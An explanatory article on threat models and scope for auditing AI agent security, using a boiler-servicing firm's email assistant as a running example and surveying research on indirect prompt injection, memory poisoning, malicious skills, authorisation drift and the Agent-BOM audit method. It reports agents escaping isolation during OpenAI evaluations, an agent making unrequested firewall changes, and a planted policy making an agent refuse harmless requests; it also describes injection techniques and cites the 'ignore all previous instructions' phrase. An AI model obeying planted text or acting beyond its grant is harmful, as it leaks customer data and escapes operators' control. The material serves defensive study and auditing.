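# Threat models for auditing the application-layer security of AI agents: attackers, trusted components and scope

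## Agentic workflows, threat models and trusted components

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model, a program trained to produce text, works through a task by reading material, deciding on steps and calling other programs to carry them out. A task done this way is an agentic workflow. It may take one exchange or several hundred, and it may involve multiple agents that message each other. Because an agent reads text written by strangers and can also send mail, change records or run code, a mistake or an attack can do harm outside the conversation. Before auditing an agent's security, an auditor has to decide what to assume.

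A threat model is a statement of what is to be protected, who may attack it, what they can do, and which components the auditor assumes to work. It determines the audit scope, which sets out the components, attackers and kinds of failure that the audit will examine and those it will leave out. People who work on agent security disagree most about which components to assume work, especially whether the language model should be one of them.

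### How a workflow runs

For example, a small boiler-servicing firm has set up an office assistant that reads incoming email, looks up customer records, keeps notes between sessions, books visits through another company's calendar tool, and sends replies. A customer, Mrs Adeyemi, emails to ask whether Thursday's visit can move to next week.

1. The email arrives and starts the workflow. Nobody at the firm has typed anything. As Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent components and their risks, points out, an agent can act on a typed command or on a standing instruction that some event sets off.
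2. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles the model's input, or context. It joins the firm's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the assistant's saved notes and the text of the email into one sequence.
3. The model processes that sequence and produces text. Part of the text has a fixed format, which the harness recognises as a request to use a tool: look up the customer with this address.
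4. The harness runs the tool call with the firm's own credentials for the customer database. The model has executed nothing. It wrote a request, and ordinary software acted on it.
5. The result comes back, the harness adds it to the context, and the model produces the next step, here a calendar booking and then a draft reply. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents written with Sajad Homayoun, describes a loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating the state, which stops when the agent has met the goal, used up its budget or refused.
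6. The harness sends the reply and writes a note to memory: Mrs Adeyemi prefers mornings. Next month that note will be part of the context, whatever caused the assistant to write it.

Most of the problems start at step 2. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and security companies, compares the context with a database query. Database engineers have found ways to keep commands separate from what visitors type into a web form. A language model, however, receives instructions and data as a single stream of tokens (fragments of text), with no built-in separation between the two. Google recommends marking off the system's instructions from other inputs, often with special control tokens. This helps, but the position paper cites repeated cases in which persistent attackers got past explicit delimiters.

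Untrusted input is any content that someone without authority over the agent could have written or altered. This includes the email, whatever the calendar tool returns, and any saved note that the assistant based on an email.

The application layer consists of an agent's prompts, retrieved content, memory, tools, permissions and messages. The model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its output), the operating system and the hardware lie below it. The boiler firm probably never sees the weights, which sit on a model provider's servers, but it can see and change most of the application layer. The calendar tool may connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to external tools and data, and the firm may add a skill, a package of instructions and often code that extends what the agent can do. Tools, skills, prompt templates and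 memory stores are all called capability objects because they give an agent an ability. The records of model calls, tool calls, memory operations and messages are an agent's telemetry, which is nearly all the evidence available to an auditor who arrives after the event.

### Threats, monitors and the trusted computing base

The vocabulary of trusted components comes from military computing. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted single computers to serve users with different security clearances, and commissioned a panel to work out how. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that the work has to begin by "defining what threats the system is to be secure against". The panel chose to defend against a malicious user, someone with legitimate access who writes programs to get at data beyond their clearance.

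In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson listed four assumptions: the use (general programming at several levels of classification), the environment (open), the threat (a malicious user) and the authorisations (unclassified to Top Secret). He added that different assumptions would produce different models of what counts as secure. For the boiler firm, the use is reading mail and acting on it, the environment is open because anybody can write in, the threat is a stranger with an email account, and the authorisations cover what the assistant may read, change and send.

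The 1972 study also has a section on what its principles do not cover. They assume that the system has correctly identified its users, that guards and locks protect the machine, that communications are secure and that the hardware works. This is an early example of written scope exclusions, and a good one because each exclusion identifies a job that someone else must do.

Testing alone did not satisfy the panel. "Tiger teams" hired to break into systems had succeeded every time the panel knew of, yet Anderson observed that even a team that failed would have proved nothing, since the security of the system would simply remain unknown. The panel wanted a mechanism whose correctness one could establish. Its candidate was the reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user behind that program may do. An implementation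 has to meet three requirements:

- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system always invokes it;
- it is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

The Honeywell 635, a commercial computer of the day, shows how demanding these requirements are. It had a hardware check that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the check suspended, so the system did not always invoke it. GCOS III could not qualify as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse.

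Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) made constant invocation a general design principle called complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. It follows that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as an "always allow" button does, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. In the boiler firm's assistant, a monitor would sit between the model's output and the tools. It could detect that the model had requested a customer record, but it would have much more difficulty establishing whether the request originated with the firm's instructions or with a sentence in an email, because the harness merged the two at step 2.

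The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), known as the "Orange Book", graded computer systems for handling classified data and brought the term trusted computing base (TCB) to a wide readership. Its reference list includes a 1979 report by G. H. Nibaldi of the MITRE Corporation that already had "Trusted Computing Base" in its title. The Orange Book defines the TCB as all the protection mechanisms in a system's hardware, firmware and software that together enforce its security policy. The term was partly a concession, because many commercial systems could not meet Anderson's requirement of smallness and the evaluators needed a name for whatever enforced the policy, even if that was the entire system. The Orange Book warns that confidence becomes harder to justify as the amount of code in the TCB grows. An agent whose harness checks its tool calls fits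 a case the Orange Book allows for, in which application software rather than the operating system enforces the policy and the TCB includes the relevant parts of both.

In a threat model, a component is trusted if the security claim no longer holds when that component fails or an attacker compromises it. The label doesn't imply, as it might in ordinary speech, that the component deserves this reliance. The Department of Defense treated that separate question under the heading of assurance. A component is untrusted if the designers have arranged for protection to survive its failure. A short list of trusted components is therefore desirable, because the security claim depends on fewer components, each of which an auditor has reason to examine.

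### The confused deputy and the planted instruction

A monitor can work correctly and still let an attack through. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could tell the compiler, a program that translates source code, which file to write its debugging output to. According to University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, where it recorded each customer's usage, but ordinary users did not. When a user named the billing file for his debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

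The compiler held authority from both its user and its own installation, and it used the installation's authority where it should have used the user's. A program tricked into misusing its own authority is called a confused deputy. The episode convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to an object. "Capability" has a narrower meaning here than in "capability object". With capabilities, the user would have had to supply a ticket for the output file, and he had none for the billing file.

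Suppose a stranger writes to the boiler firm for a quotation and adds a line, in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to include the address and telephone number on file for Mrs Adeyemi. The line enters the model's context with the rest of the message. If the model follows it, the harness looks up her record and sends the reply. Both actions pass every check because the assistant is permitted to perform them. The stranger, who has no access to the customer database, gets her details through the assistant's access.

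This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads so that the model follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on the attack, includes a two-stage version, with one prompt in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and another attached to an odd search term. In another example, the researchers encoded the planted text in Base64, which makes it look like gibberish, and told the model to decode it. The injection still worked, which suggests that filters based on suspicious wording can miss such attacks.

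An attacker can also target step 6 through memory poisoning, which means planting content in an agent's long-term memory so that it affects later sessions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which a malicious document or website put instructions into the memory feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the URL of an invisible image.

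Hardy's tickets only partly solve the problem for agents. The harness can demand a ticket for each customer record, but it would still have to determine on whose behalf the model wrote the request. Information-flow control instead labels data by origin or sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go. A rule that Mrs Adeyemi's details may go only to Mrs Adeyemi would stop the stranger's email from working, however the model interpreted it.

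### Three meanings of trusting the model

Her address could reach a stranger even without a planted instruction. Google gives the example of an agent that emails the wrong "Mike" because the request was ambiguous, and classifies such accidents as misalignment, separate from malicious manipulation. Someone could also have altered the model before the firm first used it, so that a certain phrase triggers the leak. Anderson described the same device in 1972 as a "trap door" in a program that a unique string of input characters activates.

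"We trust the model" can mean that its weights have not been tampered with, that it resists planted instructions, or that it pursues the user's aim. Each claim needs different evidence. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that the weights are the ones the provider released, but not how the model responds to a hostile email. Attack tests provide evidence about resistance, but they share the weakness that Anderson saw in tiger teams. Whether a model pursues the user's aim depends on how it behaves when nobody is attacking, and failures there can also be serious. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

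Much of the disagreement over agent security comes from mixing these meanings. Dehghantanha places the model's weights and system prompt inside the TCB, and in the same passage tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. These positions are compatible because the survey assumes that the weights are intact, not that the model will resist malicious instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the model outside the TCB and assumes nothing about it in any of the three senses.

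Apart from terminology, the survey and the position paper differ only in whether their security claims hold when the weights contain a hidden trigger. The survey's claim fails, but the position paper's should hold because the monitor blocks a prohibited action regardless of its cause. The position paper's claim therefore depends heavily on the policy, and the paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people intended. For example, if the boiler firm's rules let the assistant send any record to any address, the monitor will approve a leak.

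Threat models for AI agents take four views of where the trusted part of the system ends. The first assumes that the model service works as supplied, so the audit covers what enters it, including emails, saved notes, tools and skills. The second treats the model as untrusted and relies on the surrounding software to stop prohibited actions. The third is narrower and counts a planted instruction that the model follows as a vulnerability only if it makes the agent cross a boundary the system was supposed to enforce. In the fourth, the fewest components are trusted. Even the host machine is untrusted, so whoever controls the operating system under the agent is also a possible attacker.

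## What the attacker is assumed to be able to do

Whatever an auditor treats as trusted, they also have to state in the threat model what the attacker can reach. So far the boiler firm's attacker has been a stranger with an email account, but it could also be the company behind the calendar tool, the publisher of a skill the firm installs, or an employee with a grudge. Each can write to different parts of what the assistant reads, so a defence against one may not stop another.

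### Position, knowledge, goal and persistence

Chu (2026) reviews 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and describes an attacker along four dimensions.

Position is the attacker's place relative to the system. An external attacker has no access to the system and can only leave text where the agent will read it, as the stranger did with white type. A semi-trusted attacker, such as a malicious user, has legitimate but limited access. At the other extreme, a supply-chain attacker controls a component that the agent depends on, such as a model, a tool or a framework. Chu cites the Postmark incident, in which an MCP server for sending email used an added BCC field to copy outgoing messages to an attacker for an extended period before anyone noticed.

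An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from black-box, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, to white-box, where the attacker has full access. Planting an instruction in an email needs only black-box knowledge. The Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack is white-box because it uses a model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output, to compute a string of characters that bypasses the model's safety training. Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't fully prevent this attack. Chu notes that strings computed on open-weight models also work on closed ones, though less reliably.

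That scale measures knowledge of the system, but knowledge of the victim matters too. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studies an email and calendar assistant much like the boiler firm's. External attackers know only what they can find on company websites and professional networking profiles. Internal attackers, who include employees, contractors and vendors, know colleagues' names and current projects. Both send the same kind of disguised email, but the internal attacker's is more convincing.

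An attacker may want to extract private data (confidentiality), as the Postmark attacker did, change what the agent does (integrity), as someone seeking a false refund would, or stop the agent working (availability). Unlike the other dimensions, these goals do not range from weak to strong. Chu considers attacks on availability rare because agents are seldom their main target, but later work gives them more attention. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) considers a user whose ordinary-looking requests make an agent repeat tool calls or retries, in systems where the limits on repetition are missing or do not cover the loop. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) includes an attack that keeps an agent busy with repeated work. Either attack would noticeably raise the bill of a small firm that pays for each model call.

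Persistence runs from a single interaction to a campaign over many sessions. Chu places the computed string at the short end. The sleeper agent, a model that someone has trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, is at the long end. An auditor should record separately how long the attacker keeps trying and how long the effect lasts, because the scale combines them. For example, one email that the assistant saves to memory is a single attempt with a lasting effect, while fifty emails that each ask for an immediate leak are a long campaign that may have no lasting effect.

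### Three attacker profiles and their limits

Threat models usually bundle these dimensions into a few typical attackers. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, examine OpenClaw, an agent that people instruct through messaging apps and that can carry out system administration. They define three profiles:

- The external content attacker acts only through material that the agent reads, such as web pages, files and responses from other services.
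- The supply chain attacker distributes malicious plugins, compromises package repositories or manipulates external tools, and may get code to run when the agent starts up.
- The malicious tenant is an authorised user of a shared installation who tries to escape an isolated area, read other tenants' memory or run system commands.

All three attackers have bounded computing power. None can see the model's gradients or internal states, break the host's authentication or compromise the trusted components, which include the agent's core, the operating system, the hardware and the model's weights. Deng and colleagues also exclude hardware side channels, network-level denial of service and social engineering outside the agent's channels.

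These limits exclude the computed string, the sleeper agent, and a caller who claims to work for the calendar company and talks the office manager into installing an "update". The boiler firm may be more likely to get that call than to face any gradient-based attack. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of agent software, but someone at the firm still has to deal with the risk.

### When the user counts as an attacker

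Threat models differ sharply in how much they trust the user. Torres and colleagues trust the user fully. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), Dash, Ge and colleagues exclude attackers who can act as the user, whom they describe as stronger than the attacker they study. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) includes an attacker who writes the agent's task directly, and Chu gives users a medium level of trust, below developers and operators.

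Whether the user counts as an attacker depends largely on what the agent can reach. In Torres and colleagues' office, the assistant handles its user's own email and calendar, so a hostile user would gain little. The compiler in Hardy's story could write to a billing file that its users could not write to themselves, so the users were the threat. A workable rule is to treat the user as an attacker whenever the agent can read or do something for the user that the user could not do alone. If the boiler firm's apprentice has no login for the customer database but can ask the assistant for any address in it, the apprentice belongs in the threat model. If the firm puts the assistant behind a chat window on its website, every visitor to the site belongs in the threat model too.

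An honest user can also deliver an attack. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who reaches the assistant only through material the user supplies, such as a shared document. Dash and colleagues describe planted text that takes effect only after the user gives a common affirmative answer, such as "yes", without knowing what it approves.

### The entry channels

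*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can influence any "information or capability objects" that an agent consumes. For example, suppose the boiler firm has added a second agent to order parts, and a job sheet that both agents read and update.

| Channel | Possible writer | Access the writer needs | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | Staff, or someone using a stolen staff account | A login | The assistant hands over the customer list |
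| Retrieved documents, including email | Anyone | An email address, or a web page that the assistant consults | Mrs Adeyemi's address goes to a stranger |
| Tool outputs | The calendar company, or anyone who can fill in a calendar entry | Permission to send an invitation | The assistant cancels a week of visits |
| Memory | Anyone whose message the assistant turns into a note | One message that it saves | Customer details go to a false address for months |
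| Shared context (the job sheet) | Staff and both agents | Influence over either agent | Both agents treat an unfinished safety check as complete |
| Messages from other agents | The parts agent, or whoever has misled it | Text on a supplier's page that the parts agent reads | The assistant does what it would refuse to do for an outsider |
| Tool descriptions | The calendar company, or whoever controls its server | Control of the server or its updates | A planted instruction enters every session |
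| Skills | The publisher, or whoever takes over the publisher's account | A listing that the firm installs from | Code copies the whole customer database |

An attacker who can send user messages can use the assistant's ordinary authority without disguising the instructions. An attacker using any other channel has to pass off an instruction as information, but agents make this easy. Chu observes that most agents in effect give high trust to material from their surroundings, even though it comes from the least trusted source. Chu calls this principal trust inversion.

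An attacker needs only partial access to the documents an agent retrieves. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can add text to the agent's document collection but doesn't know how the system searches it. The attacker doesn't have to replace the genuine documents, because retrieval systems rank text by relevance without checking whether it is trustworthy.

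An attacker can attack an agent through a tool's output without owning the tool. Any free-text field that an outsider can fill in is enough. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) lists support tickets, product descriptions and earlier tool results among the texts an attacker may control.

Memory differs from these because the attacker has to get the agent to do the writing. Dash and colleagues identify four routes:

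- A document tells the agent outright to save something. The attacker needs to know only that the agent responds to plain-language instructions.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save useful information. The attacker supplies a false but useful-looking fact, which contains no command for a filter to find.
- The context fills up and the agent condenses it into a lasting summary. The attacker pads a document to trigger this and repeats the false claim so that the summary keeps it.
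- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure. The attacker arranges for the task to include a harmful step.

None of the routes requires the attacker to open the memory store, so an audit that checks only who has permission to edit it will miss them all.

Shared context extends the damage an attacker can do. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which agents coordinate through a shared ledger of plans and results. A misleading entry in the ledger can distort later decisions without any immediate sign of trouble. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that private memory limits how far an attack spreads, but a shared store, or one summariser that serves a whole fleet, can affect many agents at once.

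Tests on a single agent do not reveal attacks that arrive through messages from other agents. Lupinacci and colleagues tested 18 models in July 2025. Some refused to run a malicious command when it came from a user or a retrieved document, but ran the same command when another agent sent it. Only one agent in each multi-agent system had contact with the outside, so the attacker did not need direct access to the agent that ran the command. Newer models may refuse more often, but an auditor should still trust an agent's message no more than the least trustworthy material that agent has read.

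Tool descriptions reach the model earlier than anything else in the table except the firm's own instructions. The harness loads them when a session begins, so a hostile description is in the context before the first email arrives. A skill can also put hostile text in the context that early, and it may include code.

### Control over content and control over capability objects

Mellafe Zuvic's attacker "controls content, not code". This attacker can plant text that changes what the model writes, but can cause harm only through a tool call that the harness can inspect. Malicious code inside a tool or skill can cause harm without influencing the model. In the Postmark incident, the server itself added the extra recipient, so a monitor between the model and the tools would have detected only a permitted request to send an email. Mellafe Zuvic places the tools and the agent's runtime inside the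 trusted boundary, so a check on tool calls alone would not stop an attacker who controls code in a tool or skill.

The distinction depends on what the attacker controls, not how severe the result is. An attacker who persuades the model can also get code executed if the agent has a terminal. Lupinacci and colleagues planted text containing encoded malware and instructions to decode and run it, and most of the models did so. But the command still went through the agent's own tool, where a monitor could have blocked it.

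Some hostile skills do not rely on code. In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, the attacker publishes several skills that work together. The agent writes a record in a project folder while following one skill and reads it later while following another. A reviewer who examines the skills one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

The fourth memory route that Dash and colleagues describe leads from content to capability objects. An outsider who controls only a web page can influence a task that the agent then saves as a procedure. The agent then has a hostile skill that nobody had to publish or install. Some agents also revise their own procedures and treat each run that finishes without an error as a success, so repeated use can reinforce the harmful step. An auditor of such an agent can't assume that only supply-chain attackers write skills.

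### Delayed effects

Chu classifies attacks by how long after being planted they cause harm. The harm may come in the same model call, later in the same session, or in a later session through memory. Some attacks, such as a trigger in the model's weights, aren't bound to a session. In text-only tests of commercial models, Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, found that instructions could persist in a conversation and become active again after a harmless prompt.

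Attacks that span sessions are the hardest to audit because each session can look routine in its own log. Chu gives the example of a help-desk agent that receives a complaint about a missing refund. The attached PDF contains a line in tiny type telling the agent to remember to approve a certain customer's refunds above $500 without verification. The agent replies normally and saves a summary. Six weeks later, it retrieves that summary while handling another request and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund.

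Torres and colleagues describe a version of the attack that needs no strange instruction. An email mentions that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. At the boiler firm, the email might give a false address for a parts supplier, and the assistant would use it while doing exactly what the office manager asked.

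Pulipaka and colleagues break such an attack into three conditions: the system must write the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it. The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved).

A defence can work at any of the three points, and a test that measures only one of them cannot give the overall risk. The attacker can improve the second factor without seeing the memory store. Torres and colleagues do this by sorting a public collection of business emails into topics and wording the false note to resemble requests office workers commonly make.

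Because an attack's effects can be delayed, an auditor who arrives in October also has to decide whether to trust the notes that the boiler firm's assistant has been saving since the spring. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* takes the cautious approach of starting its memory tests with a memory store that is already contaminated. These tests show what the agent does with a bad note, but not how easily an outsider could plant one.

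### Authorisation drift

Even when the system permits each step an agent takes, the sequence can also go beyond what somebody authorised for the session. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this authorisation drift in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*.

In the paper's example, an office assistant has standing access to a calendar, email and internal messaging. A user asks it to find free meeting slots from the calendar, without reading related messages or contacting anyone. The assistant reads the calendar, but then searches related emails for context, infers a conflict and sends a message to reschedule. The access rules allow every call because the assistant holds all three permissions. The breach is visible only when someone compares the later calls with the original task.

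An attacker can cause drift by planting text that makes the next step seem reasonable. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker can influence prompts, documents and tool outputs, and can make false claims about why a step is needed, but cannot compromise the controller that sees each call before it runs. Drift can also happen without an attacker. Deng and colleagues describe a basic diagnostic request to OpenClaw that led to firewall changes and service restarts, each defensible at the time, until nobody could reach the system. An audit that covers only hostile input would miss that failure.

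Zhang and colleagues' remedy carries the authorisation forward from step to step. The session starts with a grant stating who is acting, on which resources and for what purpose. Before each call, the controller checks that the ordinary access rules allow it, that every resource it uses comes from the grant or from a verified earlier result, and that the call's authority is no broader than what it inherited from the previous step. A rejected call does not run, and later calls cannot rely on it.

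The test used 1,248 workflows, of which a correct check would block 1,008. The paper's own check let none of those 1,008 through, while the strongest alternative, which combined fixed rules with the session's history, let 509 through. The same people designed the check and the test suite, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. On a selected set of plans that language models generated blind, the paper's check caught 92.8% of the violations, and the best alternative caught 68.8%.

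The method depends on a sound grant, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to show that a grant is as narrow as it should be. This limitation matters for the boiler firm because an incoming email, not an employee's request, starts the workflow. If the assistant derived the grant from the email, a stranger could authorise the assistant's actions by sending one. The grant has to come from the firm's standing instructions. For example, these could permit the assistant to handle a request to move a visit by reading the sender's own record and the calendar, then replying to the sender. Opening another customer's record to arrange a swap would then count as drift, even if it were helpful.

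### How a weak attacker makes a system look safe

An audit's threat model can describe a capable attacker while its tests simulate only a weak one. A common shortcut is to send one fixed text, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and count how often the model follows it.

Mellafe Zuvic tested two versions of each attack on the same models and reports that the wording strongly affected whether they attempted an unauthorised action. One version crudely demanded a dangerous action, and the other presented the same action as necessary to finish the user's task. With the crude wording, gemma-3-12b-it never attempted the action, but with the second wording it did in 57% of trials. The rate rose from 3% to 46% for mistral-large and from 28% to 100% for glm-4.7. These were attempts in a sandbox, not successful breaches. An auditor who used only the crude wording would have recorded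 no attempts by gemma-3-12b-it.

Replacing one fixed text with another does not solve the problem, because the wording that works best depends on the model. In Spanish, the result for a model called Latam-GPT moved in the opposite direction, falling from 24% with the crude wording to 4% with the task-related one, although formatting difficulties may explain part of the drop. A realistic attacker therefore tries several wordings.

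Pulipaka and colleagues automate that search. One language model proposes a template for the planted text, and the researchers try it on a batch of documents. A second model suggests why the failures happened, for instance because the assistant recognised the text as untrusted, and the first model revises the template. The researchers choose the final version by how well it works on assistants not used in the search, so an attacker could do all the testing elsewhere and send the victim a single document. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* likewise assumes the attacker can test a set of skills offline and read a report of each run before publishing them.

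Restricting each attacker to one channel can mislead in the same way. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* gives each of its four attackers control of a single channel: the user's task, an external source, the memory or a skill. This helps show which channel is weak. But someone who can send the boiler firm both emails and calendar invitations could plant a claim in an email and confirm it in an invitation.

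Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate, a program that checks each tool call against rules the operator has written. The attacking model received the reason for every refusal and could revise its request over 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised requests. Mellafe Zuvic presents this as evidence about that attacker and that number of rounds, not as proof that ScopeGate is secure.

The number of attempts matters because small chances add up. If each email had a 2% chance of working and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* emails would work is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 64% for 50 emails. Fifty copies of the same email would not be independent attempts, because a model that ignores the first will probably ignore the rest. The calculation therefore fits an attacker who rewords each email.

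## Trusting the model service and auditing what enters

Suppose one of those fifty emails works, and in October the boiler firm learns that a stranger has Mrs Adeyemi's address. The firm wants to know which message caused the leak, whether the assistant saved anything from it, and whether the parts agent picked it up too. The firm can't examine the model's weights, but if it kept good records, an auditor can see what entered the model, what came out and what the tools did. Assuming the model service works as supplied lets the auditor concentrate on how untrusted material travelled through the rest of the system.

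In May 2026, Li and colleagues built an auditing method called Agent-BOM on this assumption. The name comes from the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components. Agent-BOM combines such an inventory with a record of what the agent did. The inventory alone would show the firm that its assistant includes a calendar tool, but not that a calendar entry contained a planted instruction in March.

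Trusting the model service limits an audit less than it might seem to. White text in an email, a false supplier address and a malicious skill all work against a model that nobody has tampered with, so an auditor can investigate them without judging whether the weights are intact. Checking the weights is the model provider's job. Li and colleagues expect even models with intact weights to follow planted instructions, and they designed their method to find out what happened when one did.

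Another reason to audit what enters the model is that ordinary logs don't record why an agent acted. The log entry for a deleted file can look the same whether the user asked for the deletion or a poisoned document led the model to request it. Li and colleagues call this distance between an event and the reason for it a semantic gap. To close it, an auditor has to trace the text that reached the model before the action.

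### The four-part scope statement

Li and colleagues state what their method covers and assumes in four parts:

- Risks in scope: application-layer risks that an auditor can express as a path through the agent's states and capability objects. Their examples are goal hijacking through prompt injection, drift in meaning caused by poisoned documents, contaminated long-term memory, abuse of identity or privilege, and unauthorised use of capabilities. In each case an untrusted source enters, alters the context, reasoning or decision, and then leads to a saved memory, spread to another agent or an effect outside the system.
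- Attacker: someone who can influence the information or capability objects that the agent consumes, through user input, retrieved documents, tool outputs, shared context, messages from other agents or other routes. The planted material may lie dormant before it has any visible effect.
- Trusted computing base: the attacker cannot modify the model's weights or supply a backdoored foundation model. The operating system kernel, cryptographic primitives, container sandboxes (isolated areas for running code), and the collection and storage of telemetry are secure and tamper-proof. The hooks that collect evidence do so faithfully.
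- Exclusions: the method does not prove that each reasoning step is correct or ensure that the agent chooses the best or intended action, so ordinary hallucinations fall outside it. Nor does it replace access control, sandboxing or checks that block actions as they happen.

Because of these exclusions, the firm should read a clean result to mean only that the auditor found no hostile path. The agent may still have behaved badly. For example, Agent-BOM's rule for goal hijacking requires a trace back to an untrusted input, poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message. The OpenClaw outage that began with a diagnostic request had no such source, so the rule would not flag it.

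Telemetry is the most important trusted component for the method because the auditor reconstructs everything else from it. Whether an agent's records usually deserve that trust is a separate question.

### Six questions and a graph

Investigators of conventional software ask where a problem entered, how it spread, why it took effect and what it did. For agents, Li and colleagues turn these into six questions:

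1. Where does the risk enter the system?
2. How does it evolve during execution?
3. Does it persist over time?
4. Does it propagate to other agents?
5. Why does the dangerous behaviour occur?
6. What actual security impact has it had?

The boiler firm already knows part of the answer to the sixth question, because a stranger has the address. It can use the answers to the third and fourth questions to work out whether cleaning up one session is enough.

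To answer these questions, Agent-BOM represents the system as a graph:

B = (A, V, E, α)

Here A is the set of agents, V is the set of nodes and E is the set of directed edges between nodes. A node represents something such as an email, a tool or a decision. The function α attaches security information to nodes and edges, such as a document's source, its trust level or whether a user confirmed an action.

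The nodes fall into two layers. The static layer holds what is available across runs: the agent, its code, the model, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. The runtime layer holds what appears during a run: external content, the goal as the agent understands it, the context, reasoning, decisions, actions and the observations that come back.

Some edges connect static components, such as an agent and the tools it loads. Others connect each state of a run to the next. A third family connects the layers, for example by recording that an action invoked a tool or wrote to memory. The last family connects agents through messages, delegation, shared context or shared memory.

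For the stranger's email with white type, the main path would be:

email → context → reasoning → decision → action → customer database

The last arrow goes from the runtime layer to the static layer. An auditor would find the database in an inventory and the call in a log, but needs the whole path to connect the call to the email.

Every customer's email leads to a database lookup, so the path alone doesn't prove a breach. The auditor has grounds for a finding if the attributes show that an outsider wrote the email, that the record belonged to a different customer and that nobody at the firm confirmed the disclosure. Someone therefore has to tell the system what the assistant may disclose and to whom. A monitor has the same policy problem, but here a mistake leads to a wrong audit finding after the event.

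To build the graph for OpenClaw, Li and colleagues first collected the static components from code, configuration, tool descriptions and similar files. They then took runtime events from logs of model calls, tool calls, file access and other activity. Those logs did not capture every dependency, so they added instrumentation where OpenClaw assembles the context and composes the full prompt. Without it, a log might show that the email arrived, but not that the hidden line was in the context when the model requested Mrs Adeyemi's record. Finally, they joined the pieces and attached the security attributes.

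### From a suspicious node to a verdict

An Agent-BOM rule has four parts, which Li and colleagues write as

R = ⟨v_entry, P_back, P_fwd, C⟩

The entry point, v_entry, is the node or edge where the auditor first sees something suspicious, which may not be where the attacker got in. The auditor follows the backward trace, P_back, towards the source to look for where the attacker got in, and the forward trace, P_fwd, to find the effects. C is the set of conditions that must hold before the auditor reports a particular violation.

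Li and colleagues wrote ten such rules, one for each category in a list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security. Their first case uses the rules for memory poisoning and tool misuse. The attacker takes a command that deletes OpenClaw's workspace folder and disguises it as a maintenance rule. The agent saves the disguised command, then retrieves and executes it in a later session.

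The memory-poisoning rule works through the case as follows:

1. The entry point is the operation that wrote the deletion command to long-term memory.
2. The backward trace shows that the agent had interpreted the command as a user preference after reading it in external input.
3. The forward trace shows that a later session retrieved the memory, brought it into the context and used it in reasoning.
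4. The first condition is that the saved content matches an untrusted or invalid source. The second is that the content becomes part of the basis or parameters of a later step and influences reasoning or action. Both hold, so the verdict is memory poisoning.

The tool-misuse rule requires dangerous parameters, an untrusted influence on them and an effect beyond the scope of the original task. It starts from the execution tool, whose input contains the deletion command. The backward trace leads to the retrieved memory, and the forward trace leads to an observation that the folder is gone. The two traces overlap at the saved memory, which gives the auditor one path from the attacker's text to the deletion.

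This approach can also explain harm that involves no tool call. Deng and colleagues planted a false policy in OpenClaw's memory that made the agent refuse harmless requests in later sessions. A monitor between the model and the tools has nothing to block when the model refuses, but an auditor with a good graph could trace the refusal to the planted policy.

The deletion case is easier to audit than many others because the same command appears in the external input, the memory and the tool call, so an auditor could connect them by searching for matching text. If the agent had instead saved a paraphrase about keeping the workspace tidy and later worked out the command itself, the auditor would have to judge whether the paraphrase caused the deletion.

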